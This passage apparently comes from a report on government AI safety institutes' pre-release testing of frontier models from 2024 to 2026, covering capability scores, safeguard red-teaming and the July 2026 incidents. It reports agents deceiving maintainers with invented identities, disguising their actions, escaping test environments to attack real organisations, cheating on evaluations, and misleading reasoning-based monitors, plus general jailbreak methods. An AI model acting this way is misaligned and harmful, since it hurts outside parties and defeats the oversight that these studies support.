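| 3, elevated | Carry out full expert red teaming and sometimes uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance on a task | After a large jump or worrying results in tier 2 | Several weeks for the tests |

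If "several weeks" means three, the tiers take five to seven weeks in total. Staff could save some time by starting each tier as soon as the previous tier's raw results arrived, but often not enough.

Suppose a developer gives the institute access to a new model on day 1 and plans to launch it on day 15. The automated tests finish on day 4 and show a sharp rise in hacking ability. Staff start tier 2 the next day and finish it between day 11 and day 18. At best, that leaves three days before the launch for staff to write up their findings and the developer to fix any problems. At worst, the model has already launched. If the results show that tier 3 is needed, it can start on day 12 at the earliest and will finish around day 32, more than two weeks after the launch.

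Even the four weeks in the European Union's code of practice would be slightly too short, and the week that evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4 would cover little more than tier 1. This is awkward because developers are presumably keenest to launch the models with the largest jump in ability, which are also the ones that most need the third tier.

The institute tried to save time by preparing before it received a model. Staff wrote down the risks they were studying, the tasks, the scoring rules and the kinds of claim they expected to make. They drafted the report and had it reviewed, leaving only the final prompts and tool settings until the model arrived. This practice, which scientists call preregistration, also makes the results more trustworthy, because testers who fix the scoring in advance cannot choose a flattering method afterwards. The institute was also considering doing most of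 its testing on an earlier, similar model, though nobody had worked out how similar it had to be.

To run the most revealing tests, the institute asked developers for both a helpful-only version of the model and the version they planned to release. It also wanted to fine-tune the model and to switch its safeguards on and off. It asked to talk regularly with the developers' own testers and to see the results of their internal evaluations.

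The institute also asked for guarantees that developers would not log its tests. A company that keeps the questions may train a later model on them, deliberately or by accident, and that model's score will then exaggerate its ability. Questions about weapons could also reveal what the government knows or fears, so secrecy protects the tester too, whereas in private testing it mostly protects the developer. But a developer needs some detail to fix a weakness, and the institute was still working out how to share findings that touched on national security.

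Only named staff at the institute could see material from each test. They used one code name for the company and another for the testing exercise, so that an overheard conversation or a misdirected email would not reveal an unannounced product.

The institute tested 16 models in its first year, but it considered the science "too nascent" for evaluations to certify a model as safe. Ilott and Leung, its director and chief technology officer, wrote that the institute never endorses a model's safety and cannot publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material.

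### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

On 19 November 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes published a report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released on 22 October. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that the institutes had not previously shared results from parallel tests of an unreleased model. They published a report on OpenAI's o1 on 18 December, 13 days after the model's release.

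The institutes ran separate tests and compared their methods and findings. They tested Sonnet and o1 on biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They also tested Sonnet's safeguards but published no such test for o1. Both reports give the length of access only as "a limited period".

In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) say that staff ran practice tasks, read through the results and fixed problems that might hide the model's ability before running the full set of tests. In many tests the model worked as an agent. A program sent it the task and a record of its steps so far, the model proposed a command, and the program ran the command on an isolated computer and returned the result. This repeated until the model finished or ran out of turns.

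The institutes ran similar tests on models that were already public, to see how much the new model added. They compared the upgraded Sonnet with its June predecessor and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. They compared o1 with those three models and the upgraded Sonnet. They did not run every test on every comparison model.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
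|---|---|---|---|---|
| US institute: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK institute: hacking, technical non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK institute: hacking, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US institute: improving AI models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK institute: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK institute: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

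The hacking percentages are the share of challenges a model solved at least once in ten attempts. In the test of improving AI models, 0% means no improvement on the starting model and 100% means a result equal to the best human's. The UK institute's apprentice level corresponds to someone with one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience.

Many of the differences are too small to mean much. The UK institute's Sonnet test had only 14 apprentice-level challenges, so scores of 36% and 29% mean five and four challenges solved. Sonnet solved 13 of the US institute's 40 challenges, and the best comparison model solved 14. Changes in the set-up also affected the scores. When the institutes tested the upgraded Sonnet again for the o1 report, its score for improving AI models fell from 57% to 49%, while its apprentice-level hacking score rose from 36% to 46%.

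The o1 report's summary of the hacking tests gives o1 a score of 46% at apprentice level, but the report's detailed results and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* both give 36%. The institutes warned readers not to use the comparisons to choose between models.

The results of such tests over several years have been more informative than any single comparison. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models' average success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks had risen from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%.

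### What the models could do

In the hacking challenges, the model has to break into a computer system and find a short piece of hidden text, called a flag. The UK institute used 15 public challenges and 32 private ones. The private ones were less likely to have appeared in a model's training data and covered specific ways that criminals might use AI.

When Sonnet failed, UK staff sometimes gave it hints to see what it was missing. In one hard challenge, it consistently found two of the three flaws it needed but could not exploit the third, which involved cryptography, even with extra hints. In an easier challenge, staff told it which attack to use and supplied part of the code, but it still failed to write a working attack. These trials are better evidence of how a person might use the model than a failed attempt alone. A criminal with some skill would have got useful help from Sonnet on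 the first challenge but would have had to do the hardest part alone.

The clearest new ability appeared in o1. It solved every public hacking challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. It solved one of those three in all ten attempts, although the fastest human team in the original competition had needed 42 minutes. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whom few private groups could call on, reviewed the models' work for the US institute.

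The o1 results also show a drawback of testing an early version. The model had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) had to adapt their software to recover from errors. On a UK test that involved faulty tools, o1 scored 24%, while the older o1-preview scored 73%. A defect in the unfinished version seems a more likely explanation than a real loss of ability, though the report does not establish the cause. The UK institute said that time constraints and other limitations prevented it from estimating the most that o1 could do.

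For biology, the US institute used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public test of practical research skills. The five sets of questions covered DNA and protein sequences, cloning, laboratory protocols, figures and tables. With access to biology software, Sonnet slightly outperformed human experts on the sequence questions and roughly matched them on tables, but scored well below them on the rest. o1, also with access to such software, came close to the experts on sequences.

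The US institute then rewrote some of the sequence questions so that o1 had to answer without a list of options. Its accuracy generally fell, which suggests that the options had helped. Many of the wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 instead of 379. The institute counted these as failures, though a biologist might have found them useful.

All these questions concerned ordinary laboratory work. The US institute did not test the models' knowledge of biological weapons and remained unsure how o1's scores related to real danger. The UK institute also tested both models on biology but published none of its findings. It did not say whether either model was significantly more dangerous than those already on sale.

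### Sonnet's safeguards

The tests of Sonnet's safeguards gave much clearer results. When the US institute made harmful requests directly, its automated grader gave 98% of the answers the lowest score for helpfulness. The institute then tried four jailbreaks, mostly public ones that it or the UK institute had altered slightly or not at all. With each, at least half of Sonnet's answers scored four or five out of five.

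The grader was itself a helpful-only version of Sonnet, which the US institute used because an ordinary model might refuse to read harmful material. Anthropic had therefore supplied at least one thing the UK institute was asking developers for, a helpful-only model.

The UK institute began with a jailbreak it had developed against the June version of Sonnet. The unchanged jailbreak got the new version to comply with 78% of one set of harmful requests on the first attempt and 98% within five attempts. A simple template also raised Sonnet's compliance with harmful agent tasks from 13% to 84%. The new version resisted one public attack better than its predecessor, complying with 19% of requests within 20 attempts, compared with 53%.

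Jailbreaks sometimes make a model less capable as well as less cautious, so the UK institute tested for this using difficult science questions. The main jailbreak barely changed Sonnet's score, which was 60.6% without it and 60.1% with it. The institute concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person, and added that other public models had similar weaknesses.

These tests covered only the refusals built into Sonnet, not other measures against misuse, so they could not show how often real criminals would succeed. They also used little of the time or money that a serious attacker might have. Both institutes thought users would probably find better jailbreaks after the release.

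### What the developers did with the results

Anthropic knew the main findings before it launched the upgraded Sonnet, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The public learned how easily known jailbreaks worked four weeks after the launch. OpenAI also received the institutes' initial findings before it released o1. Neither joint report mentions any changes the developers made in response, and fuller accounts of fixes came only with later government tests of safeguards.

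Anthropic may have had sound reasons to release Sonnet. The model was still weak at serious hacking, and rival models had comparable flaws, so a delay would have protected few people. But Anthropic made that decision alone. The institutes told readers not to take the results as a sign that either model was safe or suitable for release, and they published no threshold for failure.

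## Government testing of safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

The joint tests of 2024 each ended with a report on a single model. In 2025 the British and American institutes took on longer projects at OpenAI and Anthropic, in which government staff attacked a company's safeguards, the company's engineers repaired them, and the staff attacked again. These projects led to far more known repairs than the 2024 tests, but almost all public information about them came from the two companies.

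### What the companies handed over

The UK institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the work continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August, but OpenAI did not tie it to either launch. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special test versions in response to what the institute had found so far.

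The institute received prototypes of unreleased safeguards, helpful-only models and OpenAI's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the testers could attack others separately. Most unusually, OpenAI shared the written reasoning of its monitors, separate models that check conversations for dangerous content. The testers could read why a monitor had classed a request as harmless, while an ordinary user would learn only that the request had gone through.

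Anthropic's project centred on its constitutional classifiers, filters that it had invited the public to attack that February. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both institutes tested several versions before release, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and kept their access afterwards. Anthropic supplied models with protections ranging from none to the full set, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences. Anthropic also gave them the design of the safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and examples of requests the filters were supposed to block.

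Anthropic also showed the government testers the classifiers' scores, which are estimates of how harmful a piece of text is. A tester whose requests are blocked can use the scores to see which rewording came closer to passing, and continue from there. This makes an attacker's job much easier. Anthropic gives testers this help because it wants to find within weeks the weaknesses that a patient criminal might take a year to find.

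The testers' special access also makes the results harder to interpret. OpenAI turned off the system that bans abusive accounts and let testers see its monitors' reasoning, and it pointed out that real attackers would have neither advantage. A jailbreak found this way proves that a flaw exists, but it is weak evidence of how soon a criminal would discover it.

### The flaws and the repairs

The UK institute's work at OpenAI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change its products, correct how it enforced its policies or train its classifiers further. The institute found universal jailbreaks against the monitors, by hand and with automated attacks, and OpenAI then used them to test whether its improved monitors were harder to evade. The institute also found faulty product settings that let harmful material in or out unchecked. Those faults were unrelated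 to the model's training, so testing the model alone would not have revealed them.

OpenAI did not publish how long these repairs took. The US institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had early access to ChatGPT agent and later attacked the released product. It found two flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI says it fixed both within one business day of CAISI's report.

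CAISI's staff at first thought the product's other protections made the two flaws useless. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. This is a good argument for a salaried team with mixed expertise. A bounty hunter, who earns nothing without a working attack, might well have dropped flaws that seemed useless, and a software specialist working alone might not have known how to hijack an AI agent.

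Anthropic described the flaws by type but did not say how many reports there were, how long repairs took, or which institute found which flaw. Government testers misled early classifiers with false information about a conversation and disguised harmful text so that the filters did not recognise it. They also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, which Anthropic was still using to improve its defences when it published. Another universal jailbreak exposed a weakness that Anthropic considered too general to patch, so the company restructured its safeguards.

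OpenAI also reported the UK institute's overall conclusion that the full set of safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end of the most intensive period, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account. The conclusion is plausible, but it is favorable to OpenAI, and the public learned of it from OpenAI rather than from the institute.

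### Who told the public

OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts on 12 September 2025. The UK institute, AISI, followed with *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, a short post that credited the companies with providing the necessary access and referred readers to their websites for details, but contained no findings of its own. NIST, the US institute's parent agency, did much the same two weeks later in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). The companies therefore chose which flaws to describe, most of which they had already dealt with.

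Ten months earlier, with much less access, the two institutes had published figures on how often known jailbreaks worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their announcements about the deeper projects of 2025 contained no figures. One reasonable explanation is that testers who have studied a company's safeguard designs can accidentally reveal more than testers who have tried a public jailbreak, and that the companies would probably have shared less if they had expected a detailed government report. This does not explain why the institutes left out the number of flaws and the time taken to fix them, since OpenAI published some of this information itself.

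The British government is also reluctant to say which models the institute tests. In January 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan declined to name them, citing "commercial and security sensitivities", according to Parallel Parliament. He added that the institute aimed to publish results where possible. Google DeepMind was publicly known to have given the institute its Gemini 3 model before release.

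The security argument is fairly weak once a model is on sale, since an attacker cannot learn how to break it just from knowing that Britain tested it. The commercial argument is easier to understand. A developer might not want rivals to know that it has a model ready for testing, and one that had refused would certainly not want that announced. But Parliament would need to know about any refusal to judge whether voluntary access works.

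The institute avoided the problem in its December 2025 trends report by combining results from more than 30 models. Its main finding on safeguards was that AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Some safeguards were improving, however. Experts needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. That comparison covers only two models and one kind of misuse, and AISI warned that the strength of safeguards varied between models.

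AISI later wrote that the report had put "hard numbers" behind what the most advanced systems could do. The numbers are useful to a minister who wants to know the general direction, but much less useful to a hospital choosing between two chatbots, because the institute's chart doesn't name the two leading systems it shows. Naming the system with weaker safeguards might have directed criminals to it. That is a good reason to withhold the name until the developer has improved the safeguards or withdrawn the model, but not permanently.

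### The evaluations of named models in 2026

AISI's work with developers kept growing after the first projects. AISI says it agreed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft, covering safeguards among other subjects, in May 2026. By July 2026 it was also attacking the monitors that AI companies use internally. It published several evaluations of individual models under its own name in 2026.

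| Model | Main result | Timing of the tests | First published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts | Not stated; Anthropic announced the model on 7 April | The UK institute |
| Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | Took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts | After the announcement of the first version | The UK institute |
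| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Took over the same network in 1 of 10 attempts; testers found a universal jailbreak | Before release | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Took malicious actions outside its assignment in 60 of 499 simulations | At least partly before release | OpenAI |

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated network. The attack ran from exploring the system to controlling all of it, and AISI estimated that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across its attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

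The network was easier to attack than most real ones because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, but this showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment because it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came first.

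About a month later, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version took over the company network in six out of ten attempts and completed the industrial simulation in three. Anyone relying on the April results alone would have underestimated the model by mid-May, which is a strong practical reason to keep testing after a launch.

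Each model had only ten attempts, so the difference between GPT-5.5's one success and Mythos Preview's three could easily be luck. The institute judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall across the narrower hacking tasks, which test skills in isolation, but its lead was within the margin of error.

### The GPT-5.5 jailbreak

The UK institute tested GPT-5.5's capabilities and whether its safeguards would stop people from using it for crime. OpenAI supplied a version representative of the one it planned to launch and another that refused fewer hacking requests. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of expert-level tasks when given five attempts at each, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4.

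The testers then attacked the safeguards and, after six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak for the version they tested. It obtained forbidden answers to every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had given them, including in longer exchanges where the model worked as an agent. The jailbreak is more worrying because the same model could sometimes take over a weak network.

Early access made the finding much more useful. The institute could warn OpenAI before the public, including criminals, had the model. It could also measure the jailbreak against OpenAI's own list of requests, whereas a researcher who found the same method after launch would have had to guess which requests the company most wanted to block.

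OpenAI made several updates to the safeguards in response, but the version it sent back to the institute had a configuration fault, so the testers could not check whether the final safeguards stopped their attack. OpenAI disclosed this in the system card and launched the model. It also reported that the final safeguards blocked every verified severe hacking jailbreak from its other external red-teaming campaigns. The institute's jailbreak came from a separate exercise, so this result does not show whether the safeguards blocked it.

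OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an awkward fact it could have left out. But repeating a known attack should take much less time than inventing one, and the company did not explain why it couldn't fix the flaw and let the institute try again before launch. The published record describes a serious flaw and an attempted fix, but includes no independent confirmation that the fix worked.

OpenAI described a more systematic process for its next model, GPT-5.6. When somebody reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, applies a fix and tests it again, and it continues to do this after release. That should catch many incomplete repairs, though the company is checking its own work. For GPT-6 Astra, four private red-teaming organisations tried to jailbreak the model, using special access that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System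 Card* (2026), none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which included how much forbidden help an attack unlocked and how much it weakened the model.

### GPT-6 Astra and a missing comparison

The UK institute's published work on Astra examined a different danger, that the model might attack someone without being asked. Staff gave it difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. They tested whether it would carry out a supply-chain attack, slipping malicious code into software that other people's products rely on. Other AI models simulated the outside world, and Astra could not reach anything real. This was a sensible precaution, since agents in one of AISI's own July tests had acted against real people and organisations, as the institute disclosed.

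When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions outside its assignment in 60 of 499 simulations, or 12%. In some cases it invented false identities to deceive software developers. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, Astra took malicious actions outside its assignment in 2 of 500 simulations.

Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognized that it was in a simulation, the results would be much weaker evidence of danger. The institute was running further experiments to find out whether this was the case. It also tested whether Astra would sabotage AI safety research without being told to, and found no instances.

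OpenAI included these results in the system card it published on release day, 3 September 2026, so at least some of the testing must have come before release. In its own post on 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out this kind of unsanctioned activity more often than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI's account of the test did not include this comparison, and elsewhere in the card the company described Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

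Both statements may be correct. OpenAI based its judgement on a broad set of tests, including a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The institute tested one narrow situation and may not have finished the comparison until after the launch. But anyone who read only the company's card would not have known that Astra did worse than earlier models in that situation. This is the clearest example so far of what the public gains when a government tester publishes separately.

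### Partnership and its price

Cooperation gave the UK institute access it had no legal right to demand, including to unreleased safeguards and the reasoning of OpenAI's monitors. Even a law entitling it to a copy of each model would not have given it weekly meetings with the engineers. Both companies argued in September 2025 that sustained work finds more complex flaws than single evaluations. The redesign of Anthropic's safeguards supports this claim, since testers would have struggled to find the deep weakness behind it without knowing the system well. The companies also have a reason to listen, because they avoid public embarrassment when a government team finds a flaw privately.

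Testers who need a company's invitation to examine its next model may go easy on the current one. The governments' own statements do little to ease this concern. NIST wrote that CAISI had "assisted American AI developers", which sounds more like consultancy than inspection. In the UK government's press release for the trends report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, officials conceded that every system remained vulnerable but added in the same sentence that "huge strides are being made". The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presented the institute's work partly as proof of the country's commitment to responsible AI. A government that wants both credit for AI safety and good relations with AI companies has two reasons to prefer favourable findings.

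There is no public evidence that AISI has softened a particular finding, and it has published several that must have been unwelcome to developers. In February 2026 it announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In July it reported that models had cheated in all its evaluations of hacking ability. The post on Astra was also blunt.

Still, most of the institute's 2026 results about named models concerned what the models could do, and a company may not mind a report that its product is powerful. Anthropic was already describing Mythos as too powerful for general release when the institute confirmed how well it could hack. Safeguard failures are more embarrassing, and the institute has mostly published totals and trends about them or let the company report them first. If the institute's dependence on companies' goodwill affects its reports,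 it is more likely to stay silent about particular safeguards than to give false reassurance.

The institute can lose access to models for reasons other than its candour. In September 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from British testers at the request of the US government.

The institute could do more to reassure the public without revealing any attacks. For each company that gives it access, it could publish how many flaws it reported, how long the company took to fix them and how many of the fixes the institute had checked itself. For GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards, it would have listed one universal jailbreak and no verified fixes.

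## The July 2026 incidents during outside tests

In late July 2026, the UK institute and Irregular, the private cybersecurity tester, each learned that AI agents had attacked real people or companies during their tests. Both were measuring how well the agents could hack, using models that developers had supplied with reduced safeguards.

### The UK institute's test

On 25 July the institute began what it considered a routine test, comparing an existing cyber range (a simulated network that agents try to break into) with a new one. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' anti-hacking classifiers.

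In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the people who maintained the project, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files intended to get them or their AI coding assistants to run malicious code.

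The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. AISI reported no such actions by the other five models in their 44 runs. OpenAI (2026) said Sol had used a GitHub access token, which works like a password, that another developer's agent had left in public. Sol also made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, though the set-up did not work.

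On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour. But the unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July. Nobody had set up a system to watch the agents as they worked, so the alert came from general security monitoring.

### The tests at Irregular

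The problems at Irregular came to light after OpenAI disclosed a separate incident on 21 July, in which its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests in Irregular's environment.

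Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one test, Irregular had unknowingly given its fictional target the name of a real website. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, it attacked the real one and got into a database containing several hundred rows. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real.

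An OpenAI model also broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional target, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that a Meta model had compromised an outside organisation during Irregular's tests too.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found some runs that its first search had missed. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

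### Why the agents went out of bounds

Both sets of instructions had gaps. The UK institute's prompt listed the networks that agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how agents could use the internet. Anthropic's prompts for the Irregular tests stated that there was no internet access, but Claude found a working connection. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden flag.

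Because of the configuration error at Irregular, these gaps led to break-ins. The institute had opened the connection on purpose, but in a number of runs its faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the permitted scope. The prompt does not fully explain what happened, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Time pressure may have made errors at Irregular harder to catch. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company typically runs thousands of simulations or more before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. That leaves little time to check whether each fictional company shares its name with a real one.

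The usual safeguards were off, so nothing stopped an agent once it reached a real system. Anthropic later found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked all three incidents it first reported. But the models in those incidents still had their ordinary safety training, which should have made them more careful.

Anthropic later put more of the blame on the models. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In September it conceded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm, but it behaved much as before and stopped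 only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open internet connection.

The UK institute's test supports the revised view. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a reasoning trace in which the model judged it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", yet it apparently treated the developers there as part of the exercise. Mythos 5 behaved similarly for two testers, though one had told it that it had an internet connection and the other had told it that it did not. A single tester's mistake cannot explain both cases, although both testers had told the model to hack something. On 23 October, AISI published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack on the open-source project.

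### Who learned what, and when

| Organisation | How it learned | When it published | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Found three Irregular incidents in its own records by 24 July, and a fourth in August | 30 July; the fourth incident in September | Models, number of runs and a description of each attack; later, a full transcript of one |
| Irregular | Anthropic told it on 27 July | 14 August | A general account, with no total number of incidents |
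| OpenAI | Irregular told it on 29 July, and the UK institute on 3 August | 4 August | Both incidents, but not which model was involved at Irregular |
| UK institute | Its own security alert on 28 July | 4 August | Models, numbers of runs and actions, causes and a technical report |

No common rule set these dates. The UK institute took six days to tell OpenAI what Sol had done, and both published the next day. Irregular deliberately waited until its customers had commented publicly. If its contracts were like those OpenAI has excerpted, it would probably have needed their consent to publish a detailed account anyway. According to *Irregular Won’t Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit* (Mercer, 2026), no law required developers to search their past tests as Anthropic had done. Incidents at a developer that did not search could therefore have gone unreported.

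Anthropic notified the three affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions either. In a letter to the company, the office of US Representative Casar pointed out that the earliest incident then disclosed had gone undetected for about three months, and doubted that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. The January incident, which was disclosed later, took about seven months to find.

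The institute and Irregular were each the main source of information about their own failure, and the institute disclosed much more. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quoted Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who complained that nothing in Irregular's post was "falsifiable by an outside reader". Readers cannot tell from Irregular's account, for example, how many tests were faulty. Irregular attributed the incidents to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic described a different fictional scenario in each of its first three incidents.

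Even detailed accounts of an incident can change. In its July post on the Opus 4.7 attack, Anthropic mentioned stolen credentials and access to a database. In September, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic has since given METR unusually broad access for an independent investigation. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. The UK institute also planned a review by METR but had not settled its scope when it published in August. METR is a sensible choice, though not completely detached from either organization, since it depends on Anthropic for access to models and the institute is one of its supporters.

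### Making dangerous tests safer

A hacking test with every safeguard on mostly measures the safeguards. A test without internet access may underestimate an attacker who can look things up and download tools, and Irregular argues that some access is sometimes critical to a realistic test. But a capable model with no filters and an open internet connection can attack outsiders who never agreed to take part.

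The UK institute (AISI) now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. Staff will check that each task has a permitted solution, and they are searching past tests for similar behaviour. On 1 October AISI published an update on the changes made and the work remaining. Finer controls will be difficult to design because GitHub, for example, offers useful tools but was also where Mythos 5 carried out its worst attack. A rule that lets agents download from such a site but not post to it would presumably have prevented much of the harm they attempted.

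Irregular disabled the affected test, expanded its manual review of what models do and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It plans to check fictional names repeatedly, since somebody can register a matching website after the test is written. It also promised a white paper on safer testing, without giving a date.

Manual review alone is unlikely to be enough. Irregular put the rate of incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a tester that runs 5,000 simulations for each model would have one bad run for every two models on average. If one of a model's 5,000 runs is bad, a reviewer who reads 100 of the transcripts has only a 2% chance of reading that one. Automated monitoring can cover every run, but hacking tests ask models to carry out attacks, so the monitor has to distinguish the attacks that are allowed from those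 that aren't.

A monitor's effectiveness also depends on what it reads. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Monitors that relied on the models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled them too.

Anthropic set the most specific new rules for outside testers. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* describes the conditions for hacking tests of unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Testers should normally block every connection except the one they need to reach the model, and should verify this before each evaluation. Before a large test, they should also have the model try to escape under close supervision. Every prompt must list permitted and forbidden targets and actions. Testers should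 use the prompt to tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that it cannot, so that the rule still applies if the connection turns out to work. A monitor must end the run if the model goes out of bounds.

OpenAI's published response was less specific. In August the company promised to review how it identifies risky outside tests, agrees on their scope, handles requests for internet access or lower safeguards, and decides who must be told about an incident. It also planned to bring together government institutes, private evaluators and other developers to work on shared practices.

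These conditions are reasonable, but they give developers more say over how outsiders run their tests. A developer that does the live monitoring would also see the test questions, which the UK institute has tried to keep out of developers' logs. Developers and testers will need to agree on who does the monitoring.

### Effects on access

The clearest loss of access came when Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for "several weeks", according to Reuters. The company announced on 31 August that the tests had resumed.

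The UK institute's later loss of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 is harder to connect to its July test. The model launched only weeks after the institute reported what the previous model had done, and Ticong noted that the institute had been allowed to test Mythos 5 even though that model was also restricted to selected US organisations. But *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior US official gave a different reason. The White House wanted to check American companies' new models first, to make sure US systems were secure before partners received them. The official did not cite the institute's security.

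OpenAI did not cut the institute off after the July test, and the institute began its simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in September.

On 12 October the British government announced that the institute would keep its early access to the most powerful models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "very confident" that it could test the latest ones, but he would not promise that the arrangement was permanent while Britain relied on other people's technology (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

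## White House control of US government testing in 2026

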